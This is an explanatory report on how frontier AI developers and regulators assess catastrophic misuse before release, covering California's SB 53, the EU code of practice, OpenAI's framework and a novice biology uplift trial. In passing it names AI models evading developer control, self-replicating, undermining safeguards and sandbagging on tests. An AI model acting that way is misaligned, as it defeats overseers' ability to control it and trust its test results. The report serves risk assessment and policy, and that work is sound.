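# Assessing catastrophic misuse before an AI model is released: what developers test, what regulators learn, and what stays hidden

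## What these assessments are and why they are done before release

In a pre-release misuse assessment, an AI developer tries to find out whether someone could use a new model to cause mass harm, before outsiders get access to it. The companies concerned are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few other frontier developers, meaning those that train the most capable general-purpose models. They mostly look for the same dangers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. The threats that come up most often are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. Harm that a model does on its own account is a separate problem, though the two are harder to tell apart once a person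 can give a model a target and leave it to work alone.

In a typical assessment, staff search for ways the model could do damage and write them up as threat scenarios, which describe step by step how a certain kind of attacker would use the model to cause harm. They test whether the model has the abilities each scenario requires, and try hard to draw those abilities out because a half-hearted test makes a model look weaker than it is. They also attack their own safeguards, such as the refusals trained into the model and the filters around it. Senior people then compare the results with danger levels the company set in advance, and decide whether to release the model, release it with more protection, or hold it back. Finally, the company reports its findings, usually in a system card (the public document that accompanies a new model) and increasingly to governments as well. Practice is less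 consistent than this outline. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve frameworks, and a stated intention to draw out a model's full abilities in only seven.

The assessments come before release because release can be hard to undo, and how hard depends on the form it takes. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers and sells access can start with a few testers and admit more people as evidence of safety builds up, as Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues recommended in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). It can also withdraw access later. In 2026 the US government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Suspending access prevents further use of the model but cannot reverse what users have already done with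 it.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model, anyone can copy them and the developer cannot recall the copies. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the files on several websites, according to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The paper also notes that training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars at the time, while running a finished one cost vastly less, so far more people could afford to misuse such a model than to build it. In July 2024, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, advised the federal government to set criteria for which models need testing before their weights become widely available.

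Testing is also useful well before release. Thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and a company's own engineers may use it heavily before customers do. For these reasons, Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to study smaller models before a big training run, test at intervals during the run, and consider testing again before internal use.

### What California counts as catastrophic

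California's legislators put a legal definition on all this in 2025, in Senate Bill 53. It sits in section 22757.11(c) of the state's Business and Professions Code, and the full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage or loss, from one incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

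- it gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The threshold is much lower than the one researchers used two years earlier, when Shevlane and colleagues defined "extreme" risk in terms of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

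Legislators also included some exclusions. One covers information that a person could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the legal term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that its model added nothing. The other exclusions cover lawful federal activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

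The legislators wrote a clause about assistance with biological weapons but none about assistance with cyberattacks. Grammatically, the condition about human oversight applies to cyberattacks as well as to murder and theft. The definition therefore probably covers a criminal who uses an autonomous agent to attack a hospital network and leaves it unsupervised. It probably doesn't cover a criminal who has the model find a flaw and write the code to exploit it, then directs the attack himself, however large the damage, even though this is how people ordinarily picture cyber misuse.

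They may not have meant to leave him out. The act's opening findings list AI-enabled hacking among the catastrophic risks that could come from "malicious uses" and malfunctions. SB 1047, the bill that failed a year earlier, was also meant to prevent the use of models to cause "critical harms", including cyberattacks, according to Gluck (2024) in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. But the narrow reading is the natural one, and an early explainer, *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, summarizes the definition as weapons uplift, "autonomous crime" and loss of control.

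The gap affects reporting more than testing. Most of the frameworks METR compared cover cyber misuse whether or not a human directs it. But the reporting duties in SB 53 apply to catastrophic risk as the statute defines it, so a developer that left human-directed hacking out of its published summary could reasonably argue that it had complied.

The word "foreseeable" raises a different problem. A government would want an early look at a model in large part to find dangers that nobody has thought of, and those are hard to call foreseeable.

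### Risks that are not obvious

A non-obvious risk is one that nobody could have predicted from earlier models, headline test scores or the developer's existing list of dangers. It can take three forms: a known danger at an unexpected level, a known harm made possible by an unexpected route, or a kind of harm that nobody has listed.

Developers may know that a model could help with pathogens but not how much. Overall performance tends to rise smoothly as they add data and computing power, but particular skills can improve quite suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues give the examples of modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, though they acknowledge that researchers dispute whether such jumps are real. Abilities can also go unnoticed in a model that is already in use. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had been out for many months before researchers showed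 that getting it to reason step by step, without retraining it, made it markedly better at some tasks.

The best early example of an unexpected route to harm comes from chemistry. Researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It returned more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new compounds that it predicted would be at least as deadly. Chemical weapons were already on every list of dangers, but a tester who only asked chatbots for recipes would never have discovered this route to them. The system was a narrow tool, not a frontier model, so the case is an analogy. If anything, general-purpose models make the problem worse, because they can gain abilities from other software, including tools that did not exist when the developer ran its tests. Shevlane and colleagues list these "unknown threat models" among the limits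 of the whole method.

No one can name a current harm that is missing from every list, but the lists vary a lot. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities in 2023, including persuasion and political strategy, and described their table as incomplete. In METR's comparison at the end of 2025, only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA named manipulation as a threat their frameworks covered, and Meta's framework dealt only with cyber, chemical and biological risks. If a harm is missing from a developer's list, the developer doesn't test for it or set a danger level, so a clean result gives no information about it. Better measurement will catch only unexpected levels of dangers that developers already measure.

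### Why tell a government early

The argument for early reporting starts from the fact that developers know more about their models than officials do. A developer has the model first, can test it with the refusals removed, and knows how it was built, while an official has only what the company publishes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, makes the argument most fully. It says that frontier labs "possess the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks".

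Bommasani and colleagues support the argument with two industries that knew more than they disclosed. Tobacco companies' private research confirmed that smoking was harmful, and in 1954 the companies were paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Oil companies received warnings about carbon dioxide in the 1960s, and ExxonMobil's researchers later modeled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies, many of which have called for transparency themselves.

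The tobacco comparison illustrates the information gap well, but it gives less support to the idea that governments act once they are informed. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. Officials then had the essential evidence, but two years later regulators required only one mild line of warning on the packet, after tobacco companies had lobbied against anything stronger.

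The other half of the argument concerns timing. Bommasani and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", a phrase taken from an international scientific report on AI safety. If policymakers act on thin evidence, their measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in capability may leave society unprepared or make it too late to act. Anderljung and colleagues had already warned that premature rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology. Early reports from developers are supposed to ease the dilemma by giving officials better evidence sooner. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026) describes this as the purpose of SB 53. It also notes that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed have since been documented, with models finding and exploiting unknown software flaws and breaking into outside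 databases.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) describes a modest, plausible way officials could use such a report. If national security experts learned that a model had new biological or cyber capabilities, they could propose further tests or new controls. They know things about weapons and adversaries that a company does not, but they can apply that knowledge only to models they have heard about.

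Reporting assessment results is itself risky. Attackers who learn that a new kind of attack is feasible know where to put their effort. Shevlane and colleagues recall the remark that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb was that it was possible. They also fear that early results would alert competitors, who might then rush their own releases. The Congressional Research Service adds that federal systems holding sensitive model details would become a target. These risks favour confidential reports to a few officials over publication. But Bommasani and colleagues point out that journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to spot technological harms, and confidential reports leave them out. A government that receives confidential reports therefore needs enough expertise of its own to tell a good assessment from a poor one.

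### From research proposal to statute

In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, suggested that developers share their risk assessments with auditors, outside researchers, regulators or the public before release. In July, Anderljung and colleagues called for registration and reporting requirements because they thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. In a footnote, they mentioned 10²⁶ computing operations as a rough marker for models larger than any trained by then.

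On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used that figure as the threshold for reporting. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require companies developing models above the threshold to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers play the part of attackers. The subjects included whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons, whether it could discover and exploit software flaws, and whether it could copy itself. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and CIO Dive reports that he called the test-reporting requirement overly burdensome.

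Governments were also collecting promises from AI companies. According to the UK government, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks and, in the most extreme circumstances, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The commitments, quoted in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, include assessing a model before deployment and taking foreseeable misuse into account. The promise on disclosure was vaguer. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that the companies agreed to be "appropriately transparent" to outsiders, including governments, which left each company to judge what was appropriate. Four more companies had joined by the time of METR's comparison.

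California next tried to make safety measures mandatory. SB 1047 would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm, and to be able to switch their models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state and objected that a bill aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security".

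The same month, he asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead the study that became the California Report, published on 17 June 2025. The working group did not endorse a particular bill, but it recommended more disclosure about testing before release, outside evaluation, and protection for whistleblowers. It also found that evidence of weapons risk had grown since the veto. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote in a system card that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May Anthropic reported in its own system card that it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The strongest recent evidence for compulsory reporting therefore came from voluntary disclosures. These reflect well on the two companies but don't show what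 others might have found and not disclosed.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) presented the law as a balance of safety and innovation. The law again uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model, and it makes large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. An EU code of practice asks its signatories to report to the EU's AI Office. In June 2026 the US federal government partly reversed its position, after the debut of Anthropic's Mythos model changed minds in the White House. Under a new executive order, the government asks developers, who may decline, for 30 days to examine a model before it goes to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

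## Searching for risks that are not already on the list

Before testing a model, someone has to decide what to test it for. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives detailed instructions for this step. It is the part of the EU's voluntary code of practice that covers the most advanced models, and companies sign the code as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. The independent experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the chapter.

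### The EU procedure

Under the code's second commitment, a company must look for risks in two ways. It starts with four that it has to assess for every model:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of persuasion or deception to distort what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

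The cyber entry is broader than the one in California's SB 53. It includes models that find software flaws or write code to exploit them, and it has no condition about human oversight. It therefore covers cases where a hacker directs every step, which SB 53 probably leaves out.

The company then has to list other possible risks under five broad headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. Examples include major accidents, damage to infrastructure, concentration of power, and risks to public mental health and to the welfare of animals and other non-humans. The company must also consider serious incidents and near misses involving this model or similar ones, and any relevant information from the EU's AI Office or its scientific panel.

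Next they cut the list down. A risk stays on it if it is "systemic", meaning it comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. To help them judge, an appendix lists features that make a risk worse, such as speed, irreversibility and the ability of a few people to do disproportionate damage. It also lists possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies in a model's behaviour, and 13 features of the model's setting, such as its access to tools and how easily an attacker could remove its guardrails. This list of sources is probably the most useful part of the procedure for finding unexpected routes to harm. A general-purpose model might one day operate tools like the drug-discovery system that proposed thousands of toxic molecules, and a team that works through the appendix has to consider what its model could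 do with them.

For each remaining risk, the company writes scenarios of how it could come about. Under the third commitment, which covers analysis, staff gather information from outside the model, such as research literature, incident databases, forecasts, studies of rival models, and interviews with experts or ordinary people. They use it to design their tests, some of which must be open-ended searches for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". They also model how the harm would unfold and estimate its probability and severity. Monitoring after release is supposed to provide new information for all these steps.

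On paper this is a real search, but its main weakness is that the company decides which risks stay on the list. If its staff decide that a candidate risk is not systemic, they don't have to write a scenario, run a test or set a danger level for it. The rules are also looser for risks outside the four that do stay on the list. A company must define measurable levels of risk for the four, including at least one that the model has not reached, but for any other risk it can use different criteria if it thinks such levels are unsuitable.

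Officials could in principle fill the gaps by telling companies what to look for. When the code came out, its chairs doubted that the AI Office was equipped to do so. They complained in their statement that "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier", and asked for a unit to do that. They also asked the Commission to set up regular reviews of the code, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Without such reviews, the four compulsory risks will stay as they are.

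### What the companies track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a shorter compulsory list. It has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI measures these before each major release and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. To become a tracked category, a danger has to meet five criteria:

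- it is plausible, in the sense that someone can identify a causal path from the capability to the harm;
- OpenAI can measure it, with tests that closely follow the potential for harm;
- it is severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- it is "net new", so that nobody could achieve the same result with older tools, such as those available in 2021;
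- the harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly repair it.

These are sensible criteria for deciding where to spend money on testing, but they work against non-obvious risks. If nobody has worked out how a capability would lead to harm, it fails the first criterion, and if nobody has built a test, it fails the second. The severity bar is also far above California's. A model that could help someone kill 500 people might pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53 and still fall below the level at which OpenAI would track it. (OpenAI says that its other safety work deals with many smaller harms.)

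Dangers that don't qualify can become "research categories". OpenAI promises to develop threat scenarios and tests for these, and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can recommend changes to the framework. In April 2025 there were five research categories. Four concerned a model acting alone or escaping oversight: long-range autonomy, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly in a test). The fifth, nuclear and radiological weapons, was the only one mainly about misuse.

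OpenAI has not yet added a wholly new danger to its tracked list. The April 2025 revision was the first since the framework's launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The revision made self-improvement a tracked category, but only by splitting up the older model autonomy category. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still has the same three headings.

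OpenAI did remove one danger, persuasion, from its list. It said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would deal with persuasion by other means, including its public rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe suggested in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk, and called the persuasive power of AI in politics "still a contested issue". OpenAI may also have removed persuasion because it fits the five criteria poorly, since propaganda tends to do its damage gradually and it is hard to trace a particular harm back to it.

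AI companies differ in which risks they list. In METR's comparison, Google DeepMind listed manipulation while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did not, and Meta's short list also left out the automation of AI research. Technology is a hard way to explain these differences, since all four companies build general-purpose models with broadly similar abilities.

Regulation has changed at least one developer's list of risks. OpenAI (2026) published a second document in May, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it meets California and EU requirements. It covers the EU code's four compulsory risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. This returned manipulation to an OpenAI safety document thirteen months after the company had removed it. However, OpenAI's older framework is still the foundation for how it handles the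 most serious risks, and manipulation is not one of that framework's tracked categories. The EU code also restored a risk that was already well known, which is easier than identifying a new one.

### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, which specialises in AI risk management. Their criteria for risk identification cover known risks, the search for unknown ones, and the modelling of how risks lead to harm.

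| | Median company | Best score on each criterion, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| All four parts of the assessment | 18% | 54% |

The right-hand column describes an imaginary company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion. Even that company would score less than 50% for identifying risks. Among the real companies, Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%.

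Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues found that the companies' frameworks concentrate on predefined categories, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and do not define a process for detecting emerging threats. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may do more than it has promised. The graders checked whether a commitment existed without judging how good it was, and they admit that scoring was partly subjective. But small errors of judgement could hardly explain scores near zero at most companies. If a company has promised nothing, outsiders also have no way to notice when it stops looking for new risks.

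### Short lists and scarce experts

Critics of fixed lists can point out that the lists reinforce themselves. Once a danger is listed, the company builds tests for it, hires people who understand it and sets a threshold, all of which staff can reuse and improve for the next model. An unlisted danger has no tests and no specialist to argue for it, so the company never gathers evidence that it should be added. After a few years, the company knows a great deal about the listed dangers and very little about any others.

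OpenAI defends its high bar by arguing that only a limited number of capabilities could create new risks of severe harm, and that the bar ensures the worst ones get enough attention. This argument has a practical basis, because few people can judge whether an idea for a new pathogen would work or whether an attack on a power grid is realistic. If a company asked them to look into every conceivable harm, they would have little time for the ones most likely to kill people.

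In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) list a much wider set of risks in five areas: misuse and crime, the integrity of information, critical systems, effects on thinking and social structures, and catastrophic and existential risks. The list includes slow changes in employment and education. Governments should certainly watch those, but it is hard to see how a developer could test a model for them in the weeks before release. Qiao and colleagues instead recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before release where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, and continuing to monitor for harms that build up slowly.

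Companies have good reason to reserve expensive tests for a few dangers, but that doesn't excuse the near-zero scores for unknown risks. A company can write down who looks for new threats, how often, and what happens when they find one, which would take very little of a virologist's time. The EU procedure is a reasonable combination of a short compulsory list and a cheaper, broader search. How well it works depends on how seriously companies take the broader search.

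### Ways of looking further

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of some more open-ended methods that the company tried on GPT-6.2. In one pilot red-teaming exercise, OpenAI gave two leading experts in pandemic science a version of the model without its usual guardrails. The experts tested whether short, open-ended prompts would elicit sensitive information about existing or new biological threats. They were imitating an attacker who has no specialist knowledge and is still looking for a dangerous idea.

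The experts concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. This is useful evidence because most tests start with a danger the tester has already chosen, and so miss this question. But only two experts took part, and the prompts were deliberately simple, so the exercise provides little evidence of what a trained biologist could get out of the same model with weeks of careful questioning. OpenAI also kept the details within the testing group in case publication drew attention to harmful ideas. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders cannot check the verdict and could not easily tell if the exercise had been done badly.

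A second method is to test for scientific creativity in general. In EUREKA-Bench, an internal OpenAI evaluation, a model must invent and implement new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. The problems concern enzyme function, molecular properties, protein stability, gene regulation, and the interactions between bacteria and the viruses that infect them. OpenAI compares the method's predictions with results that the model has not seen, and grades the novelty of the approach separately. Both grades are necessary because a model can be original and wrong, or get good results with a standard technique.

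EUREKA-Bench is based on the idea that creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research "that are hard to anticipate". Even if nobody can list them in advance, OpenAI can measure the ability a model would need to find them. However, the result is very general. A high score would be a reason to search harder in biology, but would not show where to look. A low score would be only mildly reassuring, because a malicious user might need new ideas about something quite different from prediction, such as how to avoid detection.

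A related test, Bio-Probe, measures whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, gave the model the background to each experiment, and asked it for the probability that the experiment would support a hypothesis. A model that was good at this could help any researcher, including a malicious one, avoid many failed experiments. But with 21 results, the test can detect only large differences in ability.

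The third approach, a pre-mortem, doesn't need a model. Participants imagine that a disaster has already happened and work out how it came about. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026 by Harvard's Belfer Center, applies this idea to an attack with cyber, biological or chemical means. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack, and ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

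This corrects for a bias in developers' own scenarios, which tend to focus on what the model can do and how its safeguards might fail. Developers have less reason to think about a distributor who passes on a model carelessly, or a government that ignores a warning. The predictions also let later readers check whether the exercise was any good.

All of these methods start from familiar dangers. The OpenAI exercises are about biology, and the Belfer Center chose its three kinds of attack in advance. These methods may well reveal a new route to a biological attack, but are unlikely to reveal a kind of harm that nobody has listed. The broad search in the EU code is better suited to that, because it starts from everything that people might want to protect.

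### From a worry to a number

Once someone has raised a danger, the company has to turn it into a threat scenario specific enough to test. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology contains a brief one, in which a novice with basic technical training uses the model to try to create a known biological or chemical threat. The model's help is compared with that of the tools available in 2021. In one version of the "Critical" threshold, an expert uses the model to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The two scenarios need different tests because a clear explanation of standard laboratory methods might greatly improve the novice's chances but be useless to the expert.

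*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) concludes that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. Misuse is hard to anticipate partly because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what software they build around it.

With a scenario in hand, a company can estimate the expected harm, which is the average harm per year over a long period. The calculation multiplies three things:

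expected deaths per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × deaths per success

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 50 people or groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack, 0.1% of attempts succeed, and each success kills 1,000 people on average. Now suppose a new model raises the success rate to 0.3% and changes nothing else.

| Input (invented) | Without the model | With the model | How a developer could know |
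|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 50 | 50 | Mostly a guess; intelligence agencies may know more |
| Chance of success | 0.1% | 0.3% | Can partly measure the change, must guess the starting point |
| Deaths per success | 1,000 | 1,000 | A guess based on past events and expert judgement |
| Expected deaths per year | 50 | 150 | Calculated from the three inputs |

In this example, the model adds 100 expected deaths a year, even though 99.7% of attempts still fail. A finding that the model is "rarely useful" to attackers could therefore be accurate and still miss a serious risk. Waiting for real-world evidence would not help much either, because successful attacks go from about one every 20 years to one every seven, and several years without an attack would be normal in both cases.

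Developers can measure one part of this fairly directly. In an uplift trial, they compare how well people do on a task with and without the model to estimate how much it improves their chances. But they cannot run the actual attack, so they don't learn how likely it is to succeed without the model, and the added harm depends heavily on that starting rate. If the true rate were 0.01%, the same threefold improvement in the trial would raise expected deaths from 5 to 15, which is a tenth of the added harm.

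A company can also get some evidence about its safeguards by attacking them. Suppose the safeguards kept nine out of ten attackers from getting any help from the model. Those nine would still succeed 0.1% of the time, the tenth would succeed 0.3% of the time, and expected deaths would fall from 150 to 60. But this estimate assumes that real attackers are no better at getting around safeguards than the company's testers.

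The number of attempts is even harder to estimate, partly because the model can change it. People who would never have tried an attack may do so once they believe they have expert help. If attempts doubled to 100 without effective safeguards, expected deaths would reach 300, and no test of the model before release would have revealed the increase.

The EU code requires companies to estimate both probability and severity, but the European Commission lets them give either numerical ranges or a single word, such as "moderate". When most of the inputs are guesses, giving a word may be more honest than giving a number. But an official who receives only the word cannot tell which guesses the estimate depends on, or how much it would change if one of them were wrong.

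## Measuring what a model adds to an attacker's abilities

Testing reveals more about the chance that an attempt succeeds than about the other two inputs in that calculation. Researchers call a model's effect on this chance "uplift", meaning how much more an attacker can achieve with the model than with the other tools available. To measure uplift, they compare how often people succeed at a task with the model against a baseline, which is how often similar people succeed without it.

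A ratio between the two figures means little by itself. In this invented example, the model makes success five times as likely in both rows:

| Without the model | With the model | Ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5 | 4 |
| 15% | 75% | 5 | 600 |

In the first row, 995 attempts in 1,000 still fail, while in the second, a task that usually failed now usually works. The first row could still be worse news if it describes a complete attack that would kill thousands and the second describes a routine laboratory skill. A reader told only that success became "five times" as likely couldn't tell which of these situations was meant.

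The baseline also affects what an experiment can detect. To have a 90% chance of detecting the rise from 15% to 75%, a trial would need about ten people in each group. For the rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, it would need more than 3,000 in each. Researchers are unlikely to run a laboratory trial with 6,000 novices, so they measure easier steps and must then judge what success at those steps implies about a whole attack.

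Developers must also decide which tools the comparison group may use. OpenAI's biological threshold refers to the tools available in 2021, while most experiments allow today's internet but block chatbots. A developer could instead compare a new model with its previous one, which would tend to make the uplift look small. Suppose the success rate starts at 1% and each of five successive models raises it by half. No single release looks alarming, but the fifth model brings the rate to 7.6%.

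### Four kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest kind of test because, once specialists have written the questions, putting them to each new model costs little. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, asks about practical problems that come up in virology laboratories. SecureBio, an independent group that tests models for biological risks, reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on this test, against 21.6% for human experts. Astra is the larger of the two models OpenAI released in November 2026. A high score shows that the model can provide information an attacker might need, but not whether a novice would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer, or manage the physical work.

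Multi-step tasks test whether a model can do a longer piece of work by itself. One task that SecureBio uses requires the model to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the papers that describe it. On some of these tasks, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards did better than the published results. Such tests cost more because each task needs its own working environment and scoring method, and each run uses much more computing time. They still measure only what a model can do on a computer.

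Simulated exercises are meant to cover the rest of the job. Turner quotes OpenAI's description of one by Sequitur Research, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory, a task that would have taken several weeks in a real one. The model designed the experiment, operated instruments, handled samples, dealt with its own mistakes and interpreted the data, with no human guidance after the start. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-funded facility, so it shows little about an attacker working in a garage. It also can't reproduce everything that goes wrong with real cells, because simulated samples behave only as the programmers expected and even experienced biologists can't always explain why real cells die.

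In cybersecurity, the equivalent is a practice network that the model tries to break into. It can be quite realistic because it can run the same software as a real company, but it may lack staff who notice the intrusion and respond.

The most direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial in which researchers randomly choose which participants can use the AI models. These trials are slow, and for ethical reasons they have to use harmless substitutes for the dangerous work.

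### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI models, but no instruction in the laboratory work.

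The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. Together they represent the main skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus and kept the tasks separate, so no participant carried out a complete procedure. The main outcome was the share of participants who completed the three middle tasks. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

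| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three middle tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

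(Hong and colleagues give the percentages for cell culture and for the three middle tasks together. The other percentages follow from the differences and ratios they report.)

Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed all three middle tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, and its difference was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions: 79.7% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the internet group. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

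Other measures pointed towards a modest benefit. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. They also combined the results for all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have had no effect or even made success slightly less likely.

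The trial found no significant difference, but it could have missed a real uplift. For the three middle tasks together, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of 7. The researchers sized the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. The tasks were much harder than expected, and at the success rates they saw, the researchers had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is still good evidence against a very large effect. It is unlikely that AI models in mid-2025 made a typical laboratory task five times as achievable for a novice.

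Part of the explanation is that the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials when they had to assemble DNA. The AI group put in its first requests sooner but got them right no more often. Heavy users of the models did no better at cell culture than light users, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because video is a better way to learn how to handle a pipette.

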